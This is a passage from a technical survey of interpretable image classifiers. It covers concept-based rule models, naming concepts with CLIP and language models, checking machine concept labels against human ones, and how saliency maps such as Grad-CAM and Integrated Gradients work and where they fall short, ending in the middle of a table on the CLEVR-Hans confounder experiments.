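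The rule sets are also very short, with ten rules for ten rooms and 43 for 43 traffic signs. Some rules have a single condition, such as "bathroom if unit 81 is active" and "kitchen if unit 41 is active". The training encourages each unit to respond mainly to one class, so unit 81 may do little more than detect bathrooms. If so, its rule is easy to follow but explains almost nothing, because the network recognises the bathroom before the rules apply.

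### Names that come after the rules

FOLD-SE-M produces rules about numbered filters or units, which people need names for to make sense of the rules. Padalkar and colleagues automate the naming with images in which people have marked the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter in the rules, their algorithm takes the ten images that activate it most strongly and keeps only the regions where the filter responds. It then scores each kind of object by the share of those regions it occupies. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the algorithm accepts names within 0.1 of the best score, it names the filter "cabinets, door".

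These names are themselves a post-hoc explanation, since renaming filter 54 from "bathtub" to "sofa" would not change any predicted label. A CBM's concept names can be wrong too, but its training at least penalises "red crown" scores that differ from the human annotations.

To check the names, Padalkar and colleagues looked at test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as accurate for an image if at least one of the listed objects was visible in the region where the filter responded. Filters with longer lists of objects predictably did better, but a name like "cabinets, door, drawer" is a less specific description of what the filter detects.

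The naming works less well for transformers. In the rules for three rooms, Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" unit responded consistently to beds, but the other two units responded to mixtures of features, and they acknowledge that some names can mislead. Taken literally, one of the rules for ten rooms classifies an image as a kitchen if it contains a floor, and another classifies it as a home office if it contains a bed. An earlier rule classifies an image as a bedroom if only the first of two "bed" units is active, so the home office rule applies only when both are active. The ten-room model is right 94% of the time. A person can follow each of its rules from conditions to label, as the third premise requires, and still misunderstand what it detects.

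### A new rule for each image

Barbiero and colleagues learn rules together with the network, using concepts named from the start. Their Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) builds on concept embeddings, the vectors that a CEM computes for each concept. For each class, two small networks process each concept's vector. One determines the concept's polarity (whether the rule requires it to be present or absent), and the other determines its relevance (whether the rule includes it).

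In their example, the concepts are "soft", "round" and "yellow", and the rule is "banana if yellow and not round". "Soft" is irrelevant because bananas can be soft or hard. DCR applies the rule to concept scores between 0 and 1 in the following way:

- An irrelevant concept counts as 1, so it has no effect.
- A concept that should be present counts as its score.
- A concept that should be absent counts as 1 minus its score.
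- The score for the class is the lowest of these values.

If "soft" is 0.9, "round" is 0.2 and "yellow" is 0.7, the values are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score for "banana" is 0.7. The vectors influence which rule DCR builds, but the rule uses only the concept scores.

On the digit sums, DCR scored 97.4%, about the same as the systems that were given the rule for addition, and it had no digit labels either. It found, for example, that the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8 in either order. Barbiero and colleagues also tested, on artificial and chemical data, how much the explanations change when the input changes slightly. DCR's rules were much more stable than the explanations of a different model produced by LIME, a post-hoc method.

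DCR builds a new rule for each image, which limits what each rule can explain. Suppose it builds "banana if yellow" for one photograph and "banana if not yellow" for another. Each label would follow correctly from its rule, but the networks that chose the rules would have done the classifying. A rule shows how the concept scores led to the label for one image, but not why the model used that rule.

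One experiment suggests that the choice of rule can matter a great deal. Barbiero and colleagues trained models on one set of attributes of celebrity faces and tested them on a partly different set. Models that used only the concept scores did little better than chance, while DCR still did well. The researchers explain that DCR builds its rules from the vectors, which contain more information about how the old and new attributes relate.

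The DCR paper gives an overview of a class by collecting the rules that DCR builds for the training images and joining them with "or". It cautions that this overview may not match the model's exact reasoning. A new image can produce a rule that is not in the collection, so nobody can inspect all of DCR's rules before using it.

### A rulebook that people can check before use

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) by Debot and colleagues addresses this problem with a fixed set of rules learned during training. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For each image, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to each rule, and the model applies the rules to the concept scores.

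Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains two rules:

1. red, round and not blue
2. green, round and not blue

An image gets 0.9 for "red", 0.1 for "green", 0.8 for "round" and 0.05 for "blue". The first rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the second gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.076. If the selector assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to the two rules, the probability of "apple" is

0.95 × 0.684 + 0.05 × 0.076 ≈ 0.65

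Because both rules contain "not blue", a "blue" score of 1 would make the result zero, whichever rule the selector chooses. People can therefore confirm before using the model that it will never predict "apple" when "blue" is present. They cannot do this with DCR because it creates its rules only after it receives an image.

A program can check larger rulebooks. It converts the rulebook into one logical formula, lets the selector choose any rule, and tests whether the desired property holds for every combination of present and absent concepts. With 12 concepts, there are 4,096 combinations. Debot and colleagues used this method to confirm that a model of celebrity faces would never predict wavy hair for someone with the concept "bald". The guarantee covers the concept scores, not the images, so a model that fails to detect the blue in a photograph can still label a blue object "apple".

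Debot and colleagues compared CMR with an ordinary network, DCR, and a CBM that used a linear label predictor. All the concept-based models rounded their concept scores to 0 or 1.

| Task | Ordinary network | Linear CBM | DCR | CMR | Most rules per label in CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 83.3% | 0.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 20 |
| Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 83.3% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 20 |
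| Odd or even coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 6 |
| Celebrity faces | 65.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 63.2% | 5 |
| Ten bird species (AUC) | 64.1 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 3 |

The bird scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Even the ordinary network scored poorly, so this test provides little evidence of how much rules reduce accuracy. On the digit sums, the concept-based models had an advantage over the ordinary network because they learned from digit labels as well as sums.

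The linear CBM scored 0% on the digit sums because of the same contradiction as in XOR. For the sum 3, a linear formula would have to accept 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 while rejecting 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, which no set of weights allows. The contradiction arises only because the model had to give a separate yes or no for each of the 19 possible sums. If it could choose the sum with the highest total, as linear CBMs do for bird species, it could add digits perfectly. One solution is to give each sum s a total of s × (first digit + second digit) − s²/2. For the digits 3 and 5, the totals for 7, 8 and 9 are 31.5, 32 and 31.5, so the model would choose 8.

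In all the digit experiments with known rules, CMR found the correct ones. It also learned that a digit's colour is irrelevant to whether it is odd or even. The full rules are longer than the printed versions, which omit absent concepts for brevity. For example, a rule for adding 1 and 2 requires those two digits to be present and the other 18 digit concepts to be absent.

### What the selector can hide

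The selector can set the label regardless of the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any yes-or-no classifier if its rulebook contains a rule that is always true, a rule that requires every concept to be present, and a rule that requires every concept to be absent. To produce a "yes", the selector picks the rule that is always true. To produce a "no", it picks a false rule from the other two, and at least one is always false because the concepts cannot be all present and all absent at once.

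To discourage this, the training rewards rules that resemble the concepts in the images they apply to. This reward covers only images whose correct answer is "yes". For other images, the selector can pick any rule that happens to fail.

The results for digit sums without concepts for 0 and 1 show that some information bypasses the concepts. A model that uses only the remaining concepts cannot tell a 0 from a 1. If all digits are equally common, 64% of the pairs contain neither digit, and the best guess for the other 36% is right half the time. The model's expected accuracy is therefore at most 64% + 18% = 82%. CBMs that used decision trees or small neural networks as label predictors scored between 72.5% and 77.6%, but CMR reached 94.7% and DCR 92.2%. CMR's selector must have used the image to tell the two digits apart, and DCR's rule builders must have used the concept vectors.

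Debot and colleagues present this as an advantage because CMR stays accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. But it conflicts with the first premise, that the model computes the label from the concept scores alone. The conflict can be avoided when the list is complete. On the ordinary digit sums, CMR still scored 97.3% when the selector received only the concept predictions, not the image.

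In a further experiment, the selector made up for a bad rule. With too few rules available for each sum, CMR learned a rule for the sum 3 that allowed 1 or 3 as the first digit and 0 or 2 as the second. This rule covers 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but also 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the selector had to avoid it for those last two pairs. When the researchers added the correct rule for 1 + 2 and continued training, the old rule narrowed to 3 + 0. A person can find and repair a rule like this by reading the rulebook, which is harder to do with a neural network's weights.

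Readers can use the rulebook to prove that a model will never predict "apple" when its "blue" score is 1, but not to show that the concepts in a rule led the model to predict "apple", since the selector may have identified the apple directly and then picked a rule to match.

### Logic alongside a linear formula or a second model

Vemuri and colleagues keep the linear formula but apply it to logical combinations of concepts. Their LogicCBM pairs the concepts and computes 16 logical operations on each pair, such as "and", "or" and XOR. Because concept scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it computes the XOR of two scores a and b as a + b − 2ab. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.74, while two scores of 0.9 give only 0.18. The model learns a weight for each operation and passes the largest weighted result for each pair to the linear formula.

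LogicCBM identified 81.1% of the birds in CUB correctly, compared with 75.2% for a linear CBM. It also improved accuracy from 88.8% to 90.0% on 50 kinds of animal, and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On over 500 types of scene, both models scored around 85%. Vemuri and colleagues did not test an ordinary network without concepts, so these results do not show whether the logic closes the accuracy gap between CBMs and such a network. A CBM with a small neural network as its label predictor scored 72.6% on CUB, lower than the linear CBM, so a more flexible label predictor is not always more accurate.

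On artificial scenes with known rules, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both", LogicCBM found the correct rules and made no errors. Its rules for photographs are harder to interpret. One combination it uses to recognise the grasshopper sparrow is "primary colour grey or belly colour olive, but not both". Random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so a combination can help classify birds without reflecting a relationship that a birdwatcher would recognise. Each combination is readable on its own, but the CUB model still scores each of its 200 species with a weighted sum of 250 combinations, which requires 50,000 weights in total.

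Longer rules did not help either. Vemuri and colleagues stacked layers of logic to combine more than two concepts, and accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three. The deeper models had fewer units per layer, which may account for part of the drop.

In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules. First, a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, lists properties it finds in some of the training images. The language model then turns these into rules with at most three conditions and discards the ones it rates as implausible. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each condition holds. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its conditions, and a class's score is the score of its highest-scoring rule.

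Showing the system training images helps prevent conditions that cannot be seen in an image. For example, an earlier method that used only the class names produced the condition "presence of allergic response" for a type of white blood cell. Sinha and colleagues report that their method produces up to 50% fewer such conditions.

With one of the vision-language models tested, adding rules raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.3% on satellite images and from 11.6% to 18.1% on blood cells, which is still very poor. The rules are not solely responsible for these results, because the final score is a weighted average of the rule score and the vision-language model's own prediction. The rules had a weight of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the dataset. Increasing it to 0.9 for the satellite images reduced accuracy to 48.0%. The best results therefore depend on a prediction that bypasses the rules, and a user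 who sees only the rules is missing part of the reason for the label.

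## Naming concepts without human labels

Koh and colleagues list the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Labeling the photographs in CUB took about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Labeling ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 4,505 concepts would take more than four billion. Knab and colleagues note that real tasks rarely come with full annotations.

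An annotated dataset determines both which concepts the model should use and how to detect each one in an image. Knab and colleagues call the first decision "concept semantics" and the second "concept grounding". Without human labels, researchers have to make these decisions separately. They can work top-down, starting with a list of concept names and looking for a way to detect each one, or bottom-up, starting with patterns that a trained network already detects and looking for a name for each.

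### From names to detectors

Most of these methods rely on CLIP, a vision-language model. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of dimensions. Training on images paired with text pushed the vectors of matching pairs towards the same direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, therefore indicates how well a phrase fits an image.

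Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained image network into a CBM as follows:

1. For each class, the language model GPT-3 lists the features that are most important for recognising it, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name, near-copies of another phrase, and phrases that fit none of the training images well according to CLIP.
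3. CLIP scores every remaining phrase against every training image.
4. A new layer computes one weighted sum of the network's features for each concept. Training adjusts the weights so that each sum rises and falls with CLIP's scores for that concept.
5. The method drops the concepts for which this worked badly and fits a sparse linear formula from the rest to the labels, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

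In step 4, let q be the list of one concept's sums over all training images, and p the list of CLIP's scores for the same images. The method rescales each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry, and takes the cosine similarity:

sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ × ‖p³‖)

Cubing gives the most weight to the extreme images. An image three standard deviations above the mean gets a value of 27, while an image one standard deviation above gets 1. The score for "red head" must therefore be highest on the images that CLIP matches most strongly with that phrase, and images in the middle of the range have little effect. Step 5 drops a concept if its similarity is below 0.45 on images not used in training.

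People can correct the resulting model by editing its concept scores, as with any other concept bottleneck model (CBM). The ImageNet version mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and gave the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero changed the label to "strainer", although nobody had annotated the training images for that concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues designed filters to make the model easier to read, and these removed about half of the 9,087 phrases GPT-3 generated for ImageNet. Switching off the filters one at a time changed accuracy by at most a percentage point, so accuracy is a weak indicator of whether poor concepts got through.

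LaBo, the method in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), skips step 4 and uses the dot product of CLIP's image and phrase vectors directly as the concept score. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model cuts them into short phrases, and a program deletes any class names. LaBo then keeps 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB.

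LaBo chooses phrases by two criteria. The first favours phrases that fit only a few classes. LaBo averages CLIP's scores for a phrase over the images of each class, divides each average by their total to get the class's share, and sums share × log(share). With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal shares give −0.69, so the phrase with uneven shares scores higher. The second criterion favours a varied selection, in which every candidate phrase is similar to at least one phrase that is kept. LaBo then fits a linear layer from phrases to classes. The weight between a phrase and a class starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase about that class, which helps when there are few training images.

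Both methods replace the human annotator with CLIP, so if CLIP can't recognise a concept, the CBM will not learn it from CLIP's scores. Oikarinen and colleagues say their method works best where CLIP performs well. For small specialised datasets that already have concept labels, such as some medical ones, they recommend using the labels.

### From detectors to names

A language model can easily list concepts that the image network cannot detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from what CLIP already represents. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of vectors.

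1. CLIP turns each image in a large general collection into a vector a.
2. The autoencoder's first layer computes a strength zᵢ for each dictionary entry, replacing negative values with zero. Its second layer multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction â.
3. Training minimises ‖â − a‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero.
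4. The method compares each dictionary entry with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and names the entry after the closest word.
5. A sparse linear formula predicts the labels from the strengths, which now serve as concept scores.

Only the last step needs class labels, so Rao and colleagues could use the same named concepts for ImageNet, photographs of places, and two collections of small images.

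The names depend on the word list. Two dictionary entries that responded to bridges were both named "bridge". When the researchers removed that word from the list, the entries were named "prague" and "lisbon", and when they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the entries were given those names. In one explanation, "toaster" counts as evidence that a photograph shows a junkyard. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the corroded surfaces in the picture, which a reader could not have guessed from the word alone.

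They also asked people to judge whether the images that activated each entry most strongly had something in common and whether the name fitted. The entries did better on both counts than CLIP's original features. Entries far from any word in the list were less consistent, so a low similarity can be a sign that a name is unreliable.

A further experiment showed that the names were at least good enough to separate bird concepts from background concepts. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, but the test photographs mixed the two. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing those concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%.

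*CFM* (2026), by Kai Wittenmayer and colleagues, introduces the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model, which applies the idea to parts of an image. According to the idw press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), the model divides the image into small patches, and a small network translates each patch's vector into concepts with short names. The explanation can then show both a concept's name and where it appears in the image. If the names are right, this would answer the complaint that a saliency map marks a place without showing which of its properties mattered.

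These dictionaries contain thousands of entries, and most are irrelevant to any one task. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select a small set by comparing the concept model with a "teacher", an ordinary black-box classifier trained on the same features. The concept model starts with no concepts and gains one per round:

1. The method finds the images on which the concept model's output is furthest from the teacher's.
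2. In those images, it finds the patches that mattered to the teacher but not to the concept model.
3. Among the dictionary entries active in those patches, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrains the concept model.

Step 3 picks the entry with the largest ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c is the list of the entry's strengths on all images and R is the table of remaining differences. The rounds stop when the concept model is about as accurate as the teacher or when new entries no longer help. Step 2 uses gradients to measure what influenced the teacher's output, as many saliency maps do. An error there could lead to a poor choice of concept, but the final explanation would still be faithful because the concept model computes the label from the chosen concept scores.

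Naming comes last, when only a few dozen concepts remain. Stammer and colleagues consider it practical at that scale to use automated agents that edit or generate images to test, for example, whether a concept follows colour or shape. They add that a person should still check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands, and warn that even a correctly named concept may be a confounder.

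### Random words work too

A classifier that uses many descriptive phrases can be accurate even if the phrases don't describe what it detects. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score CUB bird photographs against descriptions written by GPT-3, and fitted a linear layer to the scores. They then repeated this with phrases made of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words classified the birds as well as the descriptions did. The random words' accuracy fell slightly with 256 phrases and sharply with 64.

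Suppose that CLIP's image vector v has D numbers and that the vectors of D phrases form the rows of a table T. The concept scores are s = Tv. Unless one phrase vector is a weighted sum of the others, T has an inverse, and v = T⁻¹s. Any linear formula w·v over CLIP's features therefore equals the formula (wT⁻¹)·s over the phrase scores. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so together they preserve almost everything in v.

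A case with two dimensions shows how this works. Let the image vector be (0.6, 0.8), and let the phrases "umbrella Tuesday" and "gravel opinion" have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The phrase scores are 0.96 and 0.28. The first feature of the image is

0.8 × 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.6

so weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on two meaningless scores recover it exactly. An explanation that cited "umbrella Tuesday" would be faithful to the computation and tell the reader nothing. A long list of sensible phrases allows the same recombination, but readers are less likely to notice because the explanation looks reasonable.

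The meaning of the phrases begins to matter when there are few of them. Yan and colleagues also tested phrases that are very alike, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". Because of this similarity, a large set of them classified birds worse than random words did, but a small set did better. The team then developed a search for short lists of phrases. It learns a few vectors that separate the classes well, keeps them near the region of CLIP's phrase vectors, and replaces each with the nearest phrase from GPT-3. With 32 phrases found this way, the model identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 40.6% for 32 phrases drawn at random from the same descriptions.

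Accuracy was still 60.4% when the search chose its 32 phrases from those GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet classes, rather than from descriptions of the birds being classified. A short list is easier to check, but its accuracy doesn't show that the phrases are the features a birdwatcher would use.

Given the random-word result, LaBo's accuracy with 10,000 phrases for the birds is weak evidence that the phrases describe what their scores measure, though the result does not show that the phrases are wrong. The sparse layer in Label-free CBM gives some protection, because recovering the features generally takes all the weights and the layer keeps only 25 to 35 per class.

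### Machine labels against human ones

Yang and colleagues asked people to check LaBo's concepts. They used the five most heavily weighted phrases for each of 20 classes in each of 11 datasets. For each phrase, annotators saw the ten images that CLIP ranked highest and selected those the phrase described. On average, they selected 14.1% of the images. The average was 22.5% when LaBo picked phrases at random instead of by its two criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria favour specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to recognise.

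When annotators saw ten images of the class a phrase was meant to describe, they selected 24.0% of them on average. Yang and colleagues still call their concepts largely understandable, visual and factual. On ImageNet, their phrases did better on both tests than phrases taken from Wikipedia. The low resolution of two of the datasets also made the task harder. Even so, the averages give little reason to trust any single phrase.

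In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine labels with existing human annotations. They gave every model the same human-made list of concepts, so the comparison tests how well the models detect concepts, not how well they choose them. The datasets were CUB bird images (112 concepts), celebrity photographs (39) and artificial 3D scenes (42).

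The labels came from CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things that a phrase describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The first number in each cell is precision, the share of concepts marked as present that were present. The second is recall, the share of concepts present that the model found.

| Source of labels | Birds | Faces | Artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
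| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The artificial scenes contain simple shapes in plain colours, which these models have surely learned. Debole and colleagues think the models failed because the images look unlike their training data. The good results on birds may be partly an artefact, at least for LLaVA. Its prompt stated the class of each image, so it could have inferred the wing colour from the species instead of detecting it in the image.

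The team then trained classifiers and measured both the labels and the concepts. In the next table, the first number is the labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the second is the concepts' AUC. Higher is better for both. VLG-CBM is a design that learns from Grounding DINO's labels.

| Model | Birds | Faces | Artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
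| CBM with LLaVA labels | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| LaBo | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.24 |

An AUC of 0.5 normally corresponds to guessing, and many of the concept AUCs are lower, so it is safer to use them to rank the models than as absolute measures. On all three datasets, Label-free CBM predicted the class labels about as well as the CBM trained with human concept labels, but its concepts scored far worse.

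Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the label, then tested how much better the label could be predicted from the model's scores for the first few concepts than from their true values. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage in the artificial scenes was 0.18 for the CBM with human labels, 0.64 for Label-free CBM and 0.81 for LaBo. But on the birds, the CBM with human labels leaked the most, at 0.10, so human labels do not prevent leakage.

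The chosen concepts can also be unsuitable. Debole and colleagues list phrases that survived filtering in published concept lists for CUB. They include "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, "a trackpad or mouse", and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond.

### Checking concepts when labels are scarce

Supporters can reply that most tasks would otherwise have no concept model. For example, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) works with chest x-rays that had no concept labels. A language model proposed the concepts, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scored them. Debole and colleagues accept that such methods greatly widen the use of CBMs, and the vision-language models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may label better, using more computation. But without human labels, nobody can compute the precision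 and recall that exposed the errors on the artificial scenes.

Later researchers therefore try to catch bad concepts using little or no annotation. VLG-CBM uses bounding boxes from Grounding DINO to discard doubtful detections. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a measure that researchers can compute before training the model to see how well a list of concepts suits a dataset. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that CLIP wrongly classifies concepts as present or absent, and separates the parts of CLIP's image vectors to reduce these errors.

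Other methods use a small amount of human input. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let experts remove concepts the model should not rely on, then retrain the model. This improved accuracy on the groups of images where the model had done worst. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, have experts annotate a small sample, then extend those labels to other images according to how close they are in the vision-language model's vector space. With as little as 1% of the data annotated (about 118 photographs for a dataset the size of CUB), this produced more accurate concepts than methods that relied on the vision-language model alone.

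## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

A saliency map needs no concept names or annotations. Anyone with a trained network can compute one for any image, often with a single extra pass. But according to the sixth premise, a map shows where in the image the evidence lies, not which property of that place influenced the classification. Methods for computing maps differ in what they measure, so it helps to look at their formulas first.

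### Four ways to compute a map

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turn gradients into a map by analogy with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, but for images very close to the one in question a linear formula approximates it, and the gradients are the weights in that formula. Let S be the class score and I(i, j, c) the value of colour channel c for the pixel in row i and column j. The importance of the pixel is

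M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

This map shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly. The formula takes the absolute value of each gradient and keeps only the largest across the three colour channels, so a reader can't tell whether more red would raise or lower the score, or whether red was the colour that mattered.

Gradients can also miss important pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat and the gradient is 0, even though the output would drop to 0 if x were 0. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients over a series of images that fade in from a baseline b, usually a black image, to the actual image x. The importance of input i is

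IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dt

where F is the network's output and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the importance of x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b). The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the output for this image and the output for the baseline.

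The choice of baseline therefore matters. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so a perfectly black patch around a cardinal's beak could never be highlighted. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that always gives equal importance to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

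Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. A feature map Aₖ is the grid of one filter's responses. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

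L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The map, often a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the image, shows which regions contained features that on balance raised the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a coarse map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat", so they multiply the coarse map by a finer gradient-based one to bring out details such as stripes.

The fourth method requires no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the probability p of the correct class at each position. The importance of a region is

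p(image) − p(image with the region covered)

An occlusion map shows how the output changes when each region of an image is hidden. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the predicted label to "tennis ball". Selvaraju and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take far less computation. However, the network was not trained on images with grey squares in them, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can drop simply because an altered image looks unnatural.

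Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that early papers compared methods mainly by how their maps looked, which leaves open whether the maps reflect how the model works at all. The sixth premise would be a problem even for a map that did so perfectly.

### Two models with the same map

Suppose a late layer has two feature maps, "grey" and "cube", each a grid of 2 by 2 cells. An image shows a grey cube in the top left corner, so both maps have a 1 in the top left cell and a 0 in the other three. The "grey model" sums only the cells of the "grey" map, and the "cube model" sums only those of the "cube" map. Each model accepts an image if its sum is above 0.5.

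For the grey model, the gradient is 1 in every cell of the "grey" map and 0 in every cell of the "cube" map, so the Grad-CAM weights are 1 and 0. For the cube model they are 0 and 1. In the top left cell, Grad-CAM gives

grey model: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

cube model: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1

All the other cells are 0, so the two maps are identical. Both are correct, since each model's evidence is in that corner. If we replace the grey cube with a red one, the "grey" map becomes all zeros, while the "cube" map stays the same. The grey model's total falls to 0 and it rejects the image, while the cube model's total is still 1 and it accepts the image.

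Covering the corner with a square does not distinguish the models either, because the square hides both the colour and the shape, so both totals fall from 1 to 0. A map of pixel gradients might show more weight on the edges for the cube model, but the reader would have to infer the property from that pattern.

A person with both images could tell the models apart, because the grey model's map for the red cube would be blank. But if every cube in the dataset is grey, the red cube has to come from elsewhere, and nothing would prompt anyone to look for one.

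The weights of 1 and 0 show exactly which property counted, but Grad-CAM loses that information when it adds up the feature maps. Printing the weights would not help much with a real network, because its feature maps are not labeled.

The same ambiguity occurs with photographs. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed a map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. It highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but did not show whether the network had used their colour, their shape or both. Across species, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body.

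### Coloured digits and grey cubes

Stammer and colleagues experimented with confounders of this kind. On their coloured digits, the saliency map highlighted the right digit but did not reveal the misleading colour. A user trying to correct the network by marking the relevant pixels would have marked the ones it already used.

They then built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The smaller version has three classes, with 3,000 training images each:

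- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training and can have any colour in the test.
- Class 2 contains a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in training and can be metal or rubber in the test.
- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no confounder.

The larger version of CLEVR-Hans has seven classes, four of them confounded, and some of its rules involve positions or counting. In both versions, one confounder is the grey colour of a cube that is itself relevant to the class. This differs from datasets where a saliency map can expose the confounder because it is somewhere else in the picture, such as a coloured spot in the corner.

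Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network, explained with Grad-CAM, with a model that works in two steps:

1. A network called Slot Attention divides the scene into objects and fills in a table with one row per object. The columns give its position and its shape, size, colour and material.
2. A Set Transformer, a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of the rows, predicts the class from the table.

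Slot Attention had already learned to recognise these properties from labelled scenes in the original CLEVR dataset, which did not have the confounders.

The team also tried to correct both models by adding a penalty during training. For the ordinary network, they simulated a user who marks the relevant objects in each training image, and penalised differences between these marks and the Grad-CAM map. For the table model, the simulated user supplied the true class rule, and they penalised differences between this rule and the model's explanation. The figures below are averages over five runs.

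| Model | 3 classes, confounded images | 3 classes, unconfounded images | 7 classes, confounded images | 7 classes, unconfounded images |
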